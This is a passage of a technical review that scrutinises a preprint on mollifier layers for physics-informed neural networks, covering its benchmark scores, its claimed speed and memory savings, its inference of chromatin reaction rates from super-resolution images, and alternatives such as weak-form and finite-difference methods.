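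The kernel may also have been too narrow to help PirateNet. A seven-point kernel on the heat grid has a radius of 0.015 and shrinks ripples whose crests are 0.1 apart by only about 6%, so curvature errors on that scale would mostly remain. But smoothing with such a narrow kernel could hardly explain why the same layer raised the PINN's Laplacian score from 0.16 to 0.99. Either the group used a wider kernel in this test, or the layer improved the PINN in some other way, such as by making it easier to train.

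On the Langevin equation, three of the four scores fell when the group added the layer. In the preprint's appendix, the group nevertheless describes the mollified versions as better than the plain networks "in all cases". The PINN's variation score dropped from 0.99 to 0.97, which means the unexplained share of the variation rose from about 2% to 6%. One would expect such a loss when the force fluctuates quickly, because averaging removes fast changes. The layer also has little to fix in a first-order equation, since the plain network has to differentiate its output only once.

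### Where the six- to tenfold saving holds

Bhartari and colleagues summarise the tests as a six- to tenfold reduction in both memory and training time. These are the measurements behind that summary:

| Equation | Measure | PINN | PINN + layer | PirateNet | PirateNet + layer | PINNsFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | Time (s) | 2,138 | 1,615 | 2,414 | 1,473 | 6,507 |
| | Memory (GB) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
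| Heat | Time (s) | 2,294 | 1,582 | 4,737 | 2,948 | 10,200 |
| | Memory (GB) | 1.20 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Reaction–diffusion | Time (s) | 3,386 | 335 | 817 | 125 | 34,487 |
| | Memory (GB) | 2.75 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.90 |

Dividing each plain network's figure by its mollified counterpart's gives the saving.

| Equation | PINN: time | PINN: memory | PirateNet: time | PirateNet: memory |
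|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 7.0× |
| Heat | 1.5× | 5.0× | 1.6× | 10.5× |
| Reaction–diffusion | 10.1× | 12.0× | 6.5× | 4.0× |

Only the PINN on the reaction–diffusion equation saved at least sixfold on both measures. Seven of the twelve figures are below sixfold. For training time, the summary is accurate for the fourth-order equation but not for the other two, where training time fell by between a quarter and two-fifths.

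This trend is expected in theory, because nested autodiff needs more computation with each order of derivative, while the mollifier layer does not. Training on a second-order equation, as in most heat and wave problems, therefore probably won't be six times as fast.

The largest savings also depend on a slow, memory-intensive baseline. On the reaction–diffusion equation, PirateNet without the layer was already four times as fast as the plain PINN and used less than a fifth of the memory. Layer normalisation may be one reason the PINN needed so much time and memory. It computes a mean, a spread and a division in every layer, and nested autodiff has to differentiate all of these again at each order of derivative.

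Penn Engineering writes that the layer radically reduced "power consumption scaling". The benchmark table lists time and memory but not power. A run that takes a tenth of the time on the same computer probably uses much less energy, but the saving on the other two equations would be modest.

### Figures that don't fit together

The heat and reaction–diffusion tests used the same PINN, the same batch size and apparently the same PirateNet, so the total time divided by the number of epochs should show how the higher order affected each model.

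| Model | Heat: seconds per epoch | Reaction–diffusion: seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| PINN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| PINN + layer | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| PirateNet | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| PirateNet + layer | 2.9 | 0.25 |
| PINNsFormer | 10.2 | 69 |

Going from second to fourth order made the plain PINN three times as slow, as expected, but made the plain PirateNet three times as fast and cut its memory use from 1.15 to 0.48 GB. The preprint doesn't give the number of grid points, so a difference in the number of batches per epoch could explain some of the changes in time. But that difference would be the same for every model, and the mollified PirateNet sped up twelvefold while the mollified PINN sped up less than threefold. The number of batches also shouldn't affect peak memory. The settings probably differed in ways that the preprint doesn't list. The group mentions varying the depth of PirateNet and PINNsFormer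 to suit each problem, although the appendix lists the same PirateNet depth for all three.

The Langevin times also seem too long for the computation involved. A grid from 0 to 1 with a spacing of 0.01 has 101 points, which fit in one batch of 200, so an epoch should be a single training step. With six million weights, the forward pass takes about 1.2 billion operations, and a full step perhaps ten times as many. A K80 GPU can perform trillions of operations per second, so a step should take a few hundredths of a second at most, but the plain PINN took 2.1 seconds. Unless the real grid was much larger, most of that time went to something other than the network's arithmetic, and a faster way of computing derivatives couldn't have saved much of it.

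The memory figures contain a clearer contradiction. The mollified PINNs used less memory than the same PINNs trained on the data loss alone (0.24 GB versus 0.8 GB on the heat equation, and 0.23 GB versus 0.4 GB on the reaction–diffusion equation), but adding a layer to a network can't reduce the memory it needs.

The mollified figures may be too low. The group reports monitoring GPU memory with two PyTorch functions, both of which return the amount in use when called. PyTorch has separate functions for the peak. A reading taken after a training step, once the program has discarded the computational graph, could miss most of the memory that the step needed. The mollified PirateNet's figures are suspiciously constant, at 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12 GB, although the heat and reaction–diffusion batches had 2,300 more points than the Langevin ones. Storing one number per neuron for those extra points,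 in eight blocks of three layers, would take about 0.06 GB.

The data-only figures could instead be too high. A batch of 2,500 points needs 2.5 MB for each set of values in a 250-neuron layer. Even with four such sets per layer, ten layers need only 0.1 GB. By this estimate, 0.24 GB is plausible for the mollified heat PINN, but 0.8 GB is surprisingly high for data-only training. If some unrelated overhead inflated the data-only runs, it probably inflated the plain PINN too.

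The choice matters for the heat equation but less for the reaction–diffusion equation:

| Assumption | Memory saving, heat | Memory saving, reaction–diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures are right | 5.0× | 12.0× |
| Mollified PINN really needs as much as data-only training | 1.5× | 6.9× |
| Data-only and plain PINN figures include the same extra overhead | 2.7× | 11× |

The memory saving on the fourth-order equation therefore looks real under either explanation. All the models could have run without it, because a K80 GPU has 12 GB of memory and the most demanding model used 2.75 GB. The saving would matter for larger networks and batches.

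### What the correlations leave out

Correlation ignores offsets as well as errors of scale. Suppose the true diffusivities at three points are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and a model estimates 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The correlation is a perfect 1, though every estimate is more than twice the true value. These estimates would be useless to a scientist who wants to know how fast heat spreads or a reaction runs.

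Relative error, the typical size of the error divided by the typical size of the true value, would be 157% in this example. It is a common measure for PINNs. Hazy Research's *BWLer (Part 2)* (2025), for example, reports relative errors as low as 10⁻¹² on standard test equations for a method that replaces the network with a polynomial. Bhartari and colleagues plot predicted against actual averages, which lets readers look for scale errors, but their results table gives no error in the parameter's own units. They also write that standard PINNs often get the magnitude of the Laplacian wrong, an error their Laplacian score can't detect.

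A low correlation can also be misleading. If the true diffusivity varies by only about 1% around its mean and the estimates have independent errors of 2%, the correlation is about 0.45, even though the estimates would be good enough for most purposes. We therefore can't infer the size of the plain PINN's errors from its poor variation scores.

The scores for the average parameter are easier to achieve than they look, because finding an average doesn't always require derivatives. Integrating the Langevin equation over the interval from 0 to 1 gives

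average force = u(1) − u(0) − average of u

If the velocity rises from 0 to 1.2 and averages 0.5, the average force is 0.7. This may be why every network scored at least 0.96 on it.

A similar calculation gives the average reaction rate for chromatin. The simulations assume no net exchange of material with the surroundings, so the term ∇²μ adds up to zero over the whole region, and the total of λφ_e equals the total of φ_h. If dense chromatin fills 30% of the region and open chromatin 40%, the average reaction rate, weighted by the amount of open chromatin in each place, is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the rate is constant, this is its exact value. This single division may well estimate the average rate better than the plain PINN, which scored 0.44. The mollified PINN's score of 0.99 for the average is less impressive than the same score for the variation in the rate would be.

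The published scores have no error bars. According to the appendix, the group averaged each model's predictions over several runs, but the number of runs isn't given. The jump from 0.17 to 0.84 on the reaction–diffusion equation is probably too large to be due to chance, especially since PirateNet shows a similar jump. PirateNet's change from 0.16 to 0.20 on the heat equation and the small losses on the Langevin equation could easily be due to chance.

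If the group averaged the predictions before computing the correlation, as the appendix seems to describe, the scores are also higher than those of a typical single run. For example, if each run's error varies as much as the true parameter and the errors are independent, a single run has a correlation of 0.71 with the truth and the average of ten runs has 0.95. The training times are for single runs, so reaching the published accuracy could take several times as long as the listed time. The same applies to the plain networks, though averaging reduces only the errors that differ from run to run.

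Two features of the design favour good scores. The group tuned its kernels by hand, and in the separate kernel tests it judged them by how well they recovered a known force. If it chose the benchmark kernels in the same way, it used information that nobody has when the parameter is unknown. The simulated data also follow the same equation that the networks use in their residual. Real materials never match a model perfectly, and tests on data from the same model can't show how well a method works despite the mismatch. If the simulation and the network also share a grid, some of their numerical errors can cancel, a problem that the mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress called an "inverse crime".

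The plain PINN may also have been a weaker baseline than necessary. To help a network follow fast changes, the group feeds it sines and cosines of the coordinates, known as Fourier features. But their frequencies run only from −3 to 3, and sin(3x) completes less than half a wave between 0 and 1. Higher frequencies might have improved the plain PINN's estimates of a rapidly varying parameter. The mollified PINN used the same features, so the comparison is still fair on this point. The possible difference in how the group estimated λ, discussed earlier, is a more serious concern.

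### Sparse data and a forward problem

The test with measurements at only 10% of the grid points would be the most relevant to many experiments, but neither the results table nor the appendix's descriptions of the three set-ups gives a separate score for it. So we can't tell how much accuracy the layer loses when most of the data are missing, or whether it loses more than a plain PINN does.

The group also tried the layer on a small forward problem, du/dx + λu = 0 with λ = 1, whose solution is a multiple of e⁻ˣ. It trained a tanh network with 64 neurons in a hidden layer for 5,000 epochs, using an eleven-point kernel. The preprint shows the prediction and the learning curves but doesn't compare the time, memory or accuracy with those of a plain PINN.

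This is an easy test. A forward solver would normally get only the equation and a starting value, but here the loss also includes samples of the solution. Smoothing does no harm, because averaging e⁻ˣ over a symmetric window only multiplies it by a constant, 1.005 for this kernel, and the result still satisfies the equation. For any linear equation with constant coefficients and no source, a smoothed solution still satisfies the equation away from the edges. This isn't true when the coefficient varies from place to place, as in the inverse problems the layer is meant for.

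If the group sampled the kernel without correcting its weights, the computed slope would be about 3% too large. A network trained on the equation alone would then approach e^(−x/1.03), which at x = 1 is 0.379 instead of 0.368. That difference would be hard to see on a plot, so a good-looking curve doesn't rule out an error in the weights.

### Review and replication

TMLR reviews papers on the website OpenReview. The review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The journal's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* base acceptance on whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. Acceptance therefore means that the journal judged the evidence adequate, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments.

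TMLR has a Reproducibility certification for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work. No such paper on mollifier layers seems to have appeared, and there seems to be no independent replication elsewhere. Anyone trying to replicate the results from the preprint would have to guess the settings it leaves out, such as the number of grid points and some of the kernel widths.

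## Estimating reaction rates in chromatin images

Work on chromatin led the Penn group to mollifier layers. After the simulated tests, Bhartari and colleagues trained a mollified PINN on microscope images of human cell nuclei to infer how λ, the reaction rate in the chromatin model, varies from place to place. Nobody has measured the true rates in those nuclei, so the group could not check these estimates against true values as it had in the simulations.

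### Dense and open chromatin

A human cell packs its DNA several thousand-fold to fit it into the nucleus. The DNA winds around proteins called histones, and together they form chromatin. The cell can read genes where the chromatin is loosely packed (euchromatin), but most genes are silent where it is dense (heterochromatin).

Enzymes convert one form into the other by adding or removing small chemical groups on the histones. Acetyl groups loosen the packing, and certain methyl groups tighten it. Biologists call these groups epigenetic marks because they affect which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence.

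Dense chromatin gathers into small domains. *Architecture and regulation of nanoscale chromatin domains* (Vinayak, Lakadamyali and Shenoy, 2026) reports that, in many types of cell, these domains typically have radii of 50 to 200 nanometres, with an average of about 100. Genes deep inside a domain tend to stay silent, while those near its edge can switch on or off when the domain shrinks or grows. If a round domain shrinks from a radius of 100 nanometres to 90, 27% of its original volume ends up outside.

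The group had already seen such changes. Vinayak, Basir and colleagues (2025), in *Polymer model integrates imaging and sequencing*, treated melanoma cells for two hours with trichostatin A (TSA), a drug that stops enzymes from removing acetyl groups. The average domain radius fell by 8%. About 7% of the genome segments they could map switched between the active and inactive states, and roughly 70% of those switches were near a domain boundary. Around 3,100 segments became active, as expected, but 1,300 became inactive.

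### The physical model

The equation in the chromatin tests comes from Kant, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Active transcription and epigenetic reactions synergistically regulate meso-scale genomic organization*. Their model tracks two numbers at each point in the nucleus: φ_d, the dense fraction φ_h minus the open fraction φ_e, and φ_n, the fraction of nucleoplasm, the watery material around the chromatin. In the simplified form that Bhartari and colleagues use, φ_d changes according to

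∂φ_d/∂t = ∇²μ + 2(λφ_e − φ_h)

The second term is the rate at which open chromatin becomes dense, λφ_e, minus the reverse rate, φ_h. The factor of 2 is there because each conversion raises one fraction and lowers the other by the same amount.

The first term describes diffusion, driven by differences in the chemical potential μ. Like attracts like in this model, so an even mixture separates into dense and open regions. With diffusion alone, large domains would grow at the expense of small ones until a single cluster remained. The reactions prevent this. For a spherical domain of radius R, Kant and colleagues write the inflow of dense chromatin as 4πRφ̄_h, where φ̄_h is the average dense fraction in the nucleus, and the loss to acetylation as (4/3)πR³M, where M is the dense fraction inside the domain. The two are equal when

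R = √(3φ̄_h/M)

At twice this radius, the inflow is twice as large but the loss is eight times as large, so the domain shrinks back.

The fourth derivatives come from the energy that the model assigns to boundaries between the phases. This energy, ½ℓ²|∇φ_d|², is higher where φ_d changes more sharply, and it adds the term −ℓ²∇²φ_d to the chemical potential. Without this energy, the equation would be second-order, but the boundaries could become infinitely sharp. Electron microscope images of a fibroblast nucleus support including it, since the chromatin density falls gradually from the centre of a domain to its edge.

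### What λ measures

Kant and colleagues measure time in units set by the acetylation rate, so λ is the methylation rate divided by the acetylation rate. "Methylation" here covers every step that makes chromatin denser, including the removal of acetyl groups. If λ is the same everywhere and no chromatin enters or leaves, the fraction of chromatin that is dense is λ/(1 + λ), or 60% when λ is 1.5.

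Penn Engineering describes the inferred rates as "how quickly" the chemical changes happen, but λ is a ratio and would stay the same if both reactions ran twice as fast. The domains would shrink by a factor of √2, because their radius is proportional to √(D/Γ), where D is the diffusion rate and Γ the acetylation rate. Estimating speed from domain size therefore requires a separate value for D.

### From the microscope to a reaction rate

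An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than 200 to 300 nanometres apart, so it can't resolve most of these domains. The group used STORM (stochastic optical reconstruction microscopy), which labels the sample with fluorescent molecules and lights up only a few at a time. Each appears as a separate blurred spot, and software finds the spot's centre. After many rounds, the centres form an image with a resolution of about 20 nanometres.

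Bhartari and colleagues then went through four steps:

1. Take a region of 1.5 by 1.5 micrometres from the image, which records only whether there is a signal at each location.
2. Smooth the signals into a continuous density z, using a weighted average in which a Gaussian bell curve gives nearby points more weight.
3. Convert z into the three volume fractions.
4. Train a mollified PINN on the result, assuming a steady state, and infer λ at each point.

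The preprint doesn't give the width of the Gaussian, σ, which affects the estimated reaction rates. For domains spaced 200 nanometres apart, a σ of 20 nanometres preserves 82% of the contrast between dense and open regions, but a σ of 50 nanometres preserves only 29%. The mollifier layer can't restore the lost detail, because the network trains on the smoothed image. But too little smoothing leaves more noise. If the signals are independent, halving σ doubles the random error in the density and multiplies the error in its fourth derivatives by 32.

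The pixel size may also affect z. If z is the average of pixels marked 1 or 0, it is the share of nearby pixels that contain a signal. Twenty well-separated signals in a square of 100 by 100 nanometres fill 80% of the pixels if each pixel is 20 nanometres wide, but only 20% if each is 10 nanometres wide. The same chromatin would then have two different densities, unless the group rescaled them.

### Negative amounts of open chromatin

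The preprint converts the density into volume fractions with these formulas:

φ_h = √(6z/7)

φ_n = ((z − 0.7)/0.7)² × 6/(7 × 0.7) + 0.2

φ_e = 1 − φ_h − φ_n

The formulas can't be right as printed. The open fraction is negative unless z is between about 0.41 and 0.74, and it never exceeds 0.059. They also imply that nucleoplasm fills 142% of the space in an empty part of the image.

This is probably a misprint. If the last 0.7 in the second formula belongs in the numerator, the factor 6/(7 × 0.7) = 1.22 becomes (6/7) × 0.7 = 0.6. The open fraction is then positive for every density from 0 to 0.74. The corrected formula would make sense if the group scaled its densities to run from 0 to 0.7, but the preprint doesn't say so.

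| Density z | Dense fraction | Nucleoplasm, as printed | Open fraction, as printed | Nucleoplasm, with 0.6 | Open fraction, with 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.42 | −0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.82 | −0.24 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.42 | −0.35 | 0.31 | −0.24 |

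Even the corrected version leaves very little open chromatin, which makes λ large because its formula divides by the open fraction. Where the density is uniform, diffusion has no effect and λ is φ_h/φ_e. The printed formulas make λ either negative or at least 12 there, while the corrected factor puts it between about 4 and 10 for densities from 0.1 to 0.6. In their polymer simulations, Vinayak and colleagues used ratios of 1.5 for a generic stretch of chromatin and about 0.45 for a chromosome from melanoma cells. These values come from a different model, but a gap this large suggests that the conversion needs calibrating.

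A more basic difficulty is also that the image provides one number at each point, but the model needs two. The formulas supply the missing number by assuming that a given density always corresponds to the same mixture of dense and open chromatin. The network therefore could not distinguish two places with equal density but different marks, even though the reactions change the marks.

### What else the estimate assumes

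Bhartari and colleagues write that the mollified PINN recovers the mean and variance of the reaction rates in the images "with high fidelity". Their evidence for its accuracy is the simulated benchmark, in which the network received the chromatin fractions directly, so the smoothing and the conversion weren't tested. In the text, they don't report numerical rates for the real nuclei or how many nuclei they analysed.

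The equation also leaves out part of the original model. Kant and colleagues include the attraction of dense chromatin to the nuclear lamina, a protein layer at the edge of the nucleus. They also include transcription, the copying of genes into RNA, which in their model turns dense chromatin into open chromatin by pulling loops of DNA out of dense domains. Without a term for transcription, its effect ends up in the estimate of λ. If transcription opens half as much dense chromatin as acetylation does, the average estimate of λ will be a third too low.

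This effect can be large. When researchers blocked transcription in HeLa cells with the drug actinomycin D, the average domain radius in STORM images was 1.61 times that of untreated cells. In a model without transcription, the radius is proportional to √(λ/(1 + λ)) if diffusion and acetylation stay the same. Starting from 0.45, λ would have to rise to 4.1 to produce that growth. Someone using this model would therefore wrongly attribute the drug's effect to a ninefold rise in relative methylation.

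Several other assumptions affect the result:

- **Steady state.** If φ_d is rising at a rate r, the estimate of λ is too low by r/(2φ_e). With r = 0.02 in the model's time units, the error is 0.03 where the open fraction is 0.3, but 0.2 where it is 0.05. This matters most soon after a drug treatment or during rapid development.
- **Length scale.** The model measures distance in units of √(D/Γ). Vinayak and colleagues note that published values for histone turnover, which affects the reaction rates, vary widely. If the assumed Γ is wrong by a factor of four, the unit of length is wrong by a factor of two, the second derivatives by four and the fourth derivatives by sixteen.
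- **Two dimensions.** The fit ignores changes in chromatin above and below the image plane. In a thin slice through the centre of a spherical domain, the two-dimensional Laplacian at the centre is only two-thirds of the full one, and the Laplacian of the Laplacian only about half.

The group could check for some of these errors using the model's equation for nucleoplasm diffusion, ∂φ_n/∂t = ∇²μ_n. In a closed nucleus at steady state, this equation implies that the nucleoplasm's chemical potential μ_n is the same everywhere. Given M and ℓ, the group could compute μ_n from the volume fractions and their second derivatives. If μ_n varied strongly across an image, the conversion, the steady-state assumption or the model itself would be wrong. The preprint lists the equation but reports no such check.

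### Inferring rates from domain sizes

In August 2025, three months after the preprint, members of the group published another way to estimate reaction rates from STORM images, this time without a neural network. In *Revealing the biophysics of lamina-associated domain formation*, Dhankhar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the radii of domains inside the nucleus and the thickness of those along the lamina. They took the diffusion and acetylation rates from the literature and solved the model's formulas for domain size to find the methylation rate and the strength of attraction to the lamina.

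They then tested the method with two drugs. GSK343 blocks EZH2, an enzyme that adds methyl groups, and TSA blocks the removal of acetyl groups.

| Change after treatment | GSK343 | TSA |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of interior domains | −18% | −11% |
| Thickness of domains at the lamina | −20% | −26% |
| Inferred methylation rate | −36% | −22% |
| Inferred attraction to the lamina | no significant change | −11% |

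Both methylation rates fell as expected, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. With diffusion and acetylation fixed, smaller domains necessarily lead to a lower methylation estimate. Squaring the change in radius gives falls of 33% and 21%, close to the inferred ones. A drug that shrank the domains by slowing diffusion would have produced the same methylation estimates.

The results for the lamina are more informative. TSA's targets include an enzyme that helps tether chromatin to the lamina, and the inferred attraction fell only with TSA. However, each group contained only four to six nuclei. The statistical tests treated the hundreds or thousands of domains in them as separate observations, which exaggerates certainty if domains in the same nucleus resemble one another.

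The two 2025 studies also interpret TSA differently. Dhankhar and colleagues infer a lower methylation rate, since their definition of methylation includes removing acetyl groups. Vinayak and colleagues simulate the drug as a higher acetylation rate and predict an 11% fall in domain radius, close to the measured 8%. Either change lowers λ, so a correct estimate of λ could confirm that the balance had shifted but not show which reaction was responsible.

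A mollified PINN could provide a map of λ within each region, which domain sizes don't. The group would need to show that the map is accurate and not just another measure of density. This is a real risk because the conversion makes all three fractions depend on density alone.

### Experiments that would test the rates

The easiest test, which needs no new cells, would be to simulate chromatin with a known λ, turn the result into an artificial STORM image made of separate points, and run all four steps on it. Repeating this with different values of σ would show how much the estimate depends on the smoothing.

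A laboratory test could treat cells with increasing doses of GSK343. Someone who did not know the doses would estimate λ from microscope images of one set of cells. A second set would receive nutrients containing heavy isotopes, which cells build into new methyl and acetyl groups, and mass spectrometry could measure how fast these groups appear on the histones. If the method works, the inferred λ should fall with the dose in the same proportion as the measured ratio of the two rates. A third set, treated with actinomycin D, would show whether a change in transcription could be mistaken for a change in methylation.

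Mass spectrometry averages over many cells, so it can't test the map. Researchers could test it by staining methyl and acetyl marks in different colours in the same nucleus. The two colours would also help to separate dense from open chromatin, a step that relies on a guess from density in the current conversion.

### Ageing, cancer and therapy

In Penn Engineering's announcement, Shenoy says the domains matter for ageing and disease because access to genes determines which ones a cell uses. Vinayak suggests that tracking reaction rates during ageing, cancer or development could lead to new therapies, because "altering those rates could redirect cells to desired states".

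Both statements are about what might become possible. The preprint tests neither, because it doesn't compare young cells with old ones or healthy cells with cancerous ones. Such a comparison would first require knowing how much the inferred λ varies between nuclei of the same kind. If it typically differed by 30% from one healthy nucleus to the next, a handful of cells wouldn't be enough to detect a 20% shift in diseased cells.

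Tracking is also difficult with STORM, because researchers have to fix the cells first, which kills them. A study of ageing would have to compare different cells of different ages. *Real-Time and Spatially Resolved Epigenetic Dynamics Tracking Beyond DNA Methylation* describes live-cell super-resolution imaging that captures fast chromatin movements. Vinayak and colleagues report that one such method has a resolution of about 30 to 50 nanometres in living cells, which is coarser than STORM but fine enough to see many domains. A sequence of live images would also provide the time derivative that the present method sets to zero.

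Drugs that alter these reactions already exist. In 2006, US regulators approved vorinostat, which works in a similar way to TSA, for a type of lymphoma. Such drugs act on chromatin throughout the nucleus and in many kinds of cell, so knowing the reaction rate at one spot would not by itself let doctors change it there. A more realistic early use would be to measure how strongly a drug has shifted the balance in a sample of cells, if λ proves more informative than domain size.

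## Other ways to estimate parameters from noisy data

Bhartari and colleagues compared the mollifier layer only with networks that use autodiff. Several other methods can estimate a hidden parameter from noisy data, but nobody seems to have tested any of them directly against a mollifier layer, so a comparison has to rely on how each method works and on its developers' tests on their own problems.

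### Weak-form methods

A weak-form method requires the equation to hold on average over a region instead of at every point. Take the heated rod, with λu″ + m = 0 and a constant diffusivity λ. Choose a smooth test function φ that is zero at both ends of the rod and has zero slope there. Multiplying the equation by φ and integrating along the rod gives λ∫u″φ dx + ∫mφ dx = 0. Integrating by parts twice then moves both derivatives onto φ:

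∫u″φ dx = −∫u′φ′ dx = ∫uφ″ dx, so λ = −∫mφ dx / ∫uφ″ dx

This formula contains no derivatives of the temperature. With φ = sin²(πx), both integrals for the first rod have magnitude 4.19, so λ is 1. The thermometer error of 0.001 sin(100x) changes the second integral by about 0.00003, so the estimate is off by less than one part in 100,000. Differentiating the same readings twice gave a diffusivity of 0.5 at one point and −71 at another.

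The estimate is so accurate because it assumes λ is the same everywhere. The formula also gives almost exactly 1 for the second rod, even though that rod's diffusivity varies. Finding those variations would require many narrow test functions. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) notes that localised test functions preserve some resolution, but narrow ones average away less noise, as narrow mollifiers do.

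If λ varies and the equation is (λu′)′ + m = 0, integrating by parts once gives ∫λu′φ′ dx = ∫mφ dx. This equation needs only the first derivative of u and no derivative of λ, so it suits the real plates for which the simple formula λ = −m/∇²u fails.

Weak SINDy uses the weak form without a neural network. SINDy stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, and it looks for the equation as well as its coefficients. The version by Messenger and Bortz (2020), in *Weak SINDy For Partial Differential Equations*, works as follows:

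1. List candidate terms, such as ∂²u/∂x² and ∂(u²)/∂x.
2. Centre copies of a test function at many points, and use its derivatives to calculate the weighted average of each term around each point.
3. Each point now gives one linear equation for the unknown coefficients. Solve these equations by least squares, drop the terms that contribute too little, and repeat.

Messenger and Bortz report that this identified many well-known equations even when the noise was almost as large as the signal. They use polynomial test functions and choose their width automatically by estimating the frequency above which noise dominates the data. *EqOD* (2026) instead builds its test functions from the exponential bump that the Penn group used.

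A mollifier layer that estimates a parameter field can't be expected to tolerate as much noise as weak SINDy, which estimates a few constants from the whole data set. If the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 readings reduces the random error to a hundredth of that of one reading, while averaging over a seven-by-seven kernel reduces it to a seventh at best.

Variational PINNs, which Ehsan Kharazmi, Zhongqiang Zhang and George Karniadakis introduced in 2019, put the weak form into a network's loss. The method multiplies the residual by each of a set of test functions, integrates, and sums the squares. According to *Beyond Residuals* (2026), this often lowers the order of the derivatives and smooths the error, but the integrals add computation. *Deep Learning in Deterministic Computational Mechanics* (2023) warns that integrating a network's output numerically can cause severe inaccuracies.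 *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes the method as replacing checks at individual points with a finite number of integrals. The loss therefore misses any residual that averages to nearly zero against every chosen test function.

There seems to be no standard result on how well variational PINNs handle noisy inverse problems. We can't infer this from the weak SINDy results, because a variational PINN still has a data loss that pulls its output towards the noisy readings.

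### How a mollifier layer differs from the weak form

Bhartari and colleagues cite the weak form as an inspiration and describe their mollifiers as localised test functions. The two methods can even use the same bump η, but they smooth different things:

| | Equation that training enforces | Field compared with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | (λu″) * η + m * η = 0 | u |
| Mollifier layer | λ(ĝ * η″) + m = 0 | ĝ * η |

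The weak form smooths the whole equation, including the source and the parameter. A mollifier layer smooths the candidate solution, and the smoothed solution must then satisfy the original equation at every grid point.

This matters where two materials meet, because the slope of the temperature jumps there and forms a corner. A mollified output can't reproduce the corner because the kernel rounds it off, but the weak form allows it. Messenger and Bortz also recovered equations from solutions too rough to have ordinary derivatives.

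The order of operations also matters for nonlinear terms. To find the second derivative of u³, weak SINDy cubes the data and then convolves the result with φ″, so it doesn't need the chain rule. But cubing noisy data introduces a bias. If the errors are symmetric about zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cubed readings average u³ + 0.03u instead of u³.

### Finite differences inside a PINN

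The simplest replacement for nested autodiff is finite differences, which estimate derivatives from the network's outputs at neighbouring points. Chiu, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *CAN-PINN*, found that this can also prevent a common failure, in which a flexible network satisfies the equation at the isolated points where an ordinary PINN checks it but is wrong between them. On du/dx = cos x with 41 points, the autodiff PINN had almost no training loss but a badly wrong solution. Because finite differences link neighbouring outputs, they reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 10 to 1,000. With 81 or more points, the autodiff PINN was more accurate than the one with plain finite differences.

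CAN-PINN combines the two methods. One of its formulas for the slope is

[û(x) − û(x − h)]/h + ½[û′(x) − û′(x − h)]

where autodiff supplies û′. For x³ at x = 1 with h = 0.1, this gives 2.71 + 0.285 = 2.995, against a true slope of 3. The central difference gives 3.01. Autodiff alone would be exact, but it wouldn't link the two points. In a simulation of fluid in a box with a moving lid, CAN-PINN with 2,601 points was about as accurate as an autodiff PINN with 40,401.

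Chiu and colleagues also used CAN-PINN to infer the Reynolds number, which measures the importance of inertia relative to viscosity. Using simulated velocities at ten points in the box, with no added noise, CAN-PINN estimated the number to within 10% when the true value was 400 and within 20% when it was 1,000. The other PINNs performed similarly, so CAN-PINN's large gains on forward problems did not carry over to this inverse problem.

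Compared with autodiff, plain finite differences cut training time by 2% to 35% in these tests, while CAN-PINN ranged from 15% faster to 8% slower. The equations were first- and second-order, so finite differences would probably save much more time on a fourth-order one.

The main disadvantage of finite differences is that they do little to suppress noise and they magnify rounding errors on fine grids. The standard five-point formula for a fourth derivative divides by h⁴, where h is the grid spacing. In single precision, rounding outputs near 1 can cause an error of about 0.15 when h is 0.05, but about 1,500 when h is 0.005. For comparison, the fourth derivative of sin(πx) is at most about 97. A mollifier layer has the same problem if its kernel shrinks with the grid spacing, but the user can keep the kernel wide.

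Bhartari and colleagues cite CAN-PINN and say that finite-difference methods lose accuracy at high orders, but they don't test one. A finite-difference baseline would have been useful because the formula is itself a convolution with a few fixed weights, so it would remove nested autodiff from the reaction–diffusion test just as the mollifier layer does. Any remaining difference in accuracy would show how much the smoothing helps.

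### The mollified graph neural operator

Lin and colleagues use a mollifier to make autodiff work on scattered points, rather than to avoid it. They start from the graph neural operator, which computes its output at a point x by adding up contributions from the data points within a radius r. As x moves, data points enter or leave this neighbourhood, which makes the output jump, and autodiff can't give a useful derivative across a jump.

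Their solution is to multiply each contribution by a weight that falls smoothly to zero at the radius:

w = exp(d²/(d² − 1)), where d = |x − y|²/r²

Here y is the position of the data point. The weight is 0.94 at half the radius and practically zero at 99% of it, so a point that crosses the radius no longer causes a jump. Autodiff can then differentiate the weights along with the rest of the network. Lin and colleagues also extend the network's internal field beyond the region by the radius r, so the derivatives are correct at the region's edge.

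On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow that includes second derivatives, training with autodiff was slower than training with finite differences but gave a relative error of 1.3%, compared with 22%. This is further evidence that autodiff can provide good second derivatives if the network is suitable.

The mollified operator mainly solves forward problems on regions of many different shapes. Lin and colleagues also used it for inverse design, such as choosing the shape of an aircraft wing section. To infer a hidden parameter, a user would still have to search for the value whose predicted solution matches the measurements.

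### Treating the equation as a constraint

The traditional approach solves the forward problem for each guess of λ, so unlike a PINN, it can't accept a larger residual in exchange for a better fit to the data. For a plate with 10,000 unknown diffusivities, changing each value in turn to see its effect would require 10,000 extra forward solutions at every step. The adjoint method finds all these effects with one extra solution.

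For a rod with (λu′)′ + m = 0 and ends held at zero, each step goes like this:

1. Solve the equation for u with the current guess of λ.
2. Subtract the measurements d to get the mismatch, u − d.
3. Solve the same equation with the mismatch in place of the heat source. Call the solution p.
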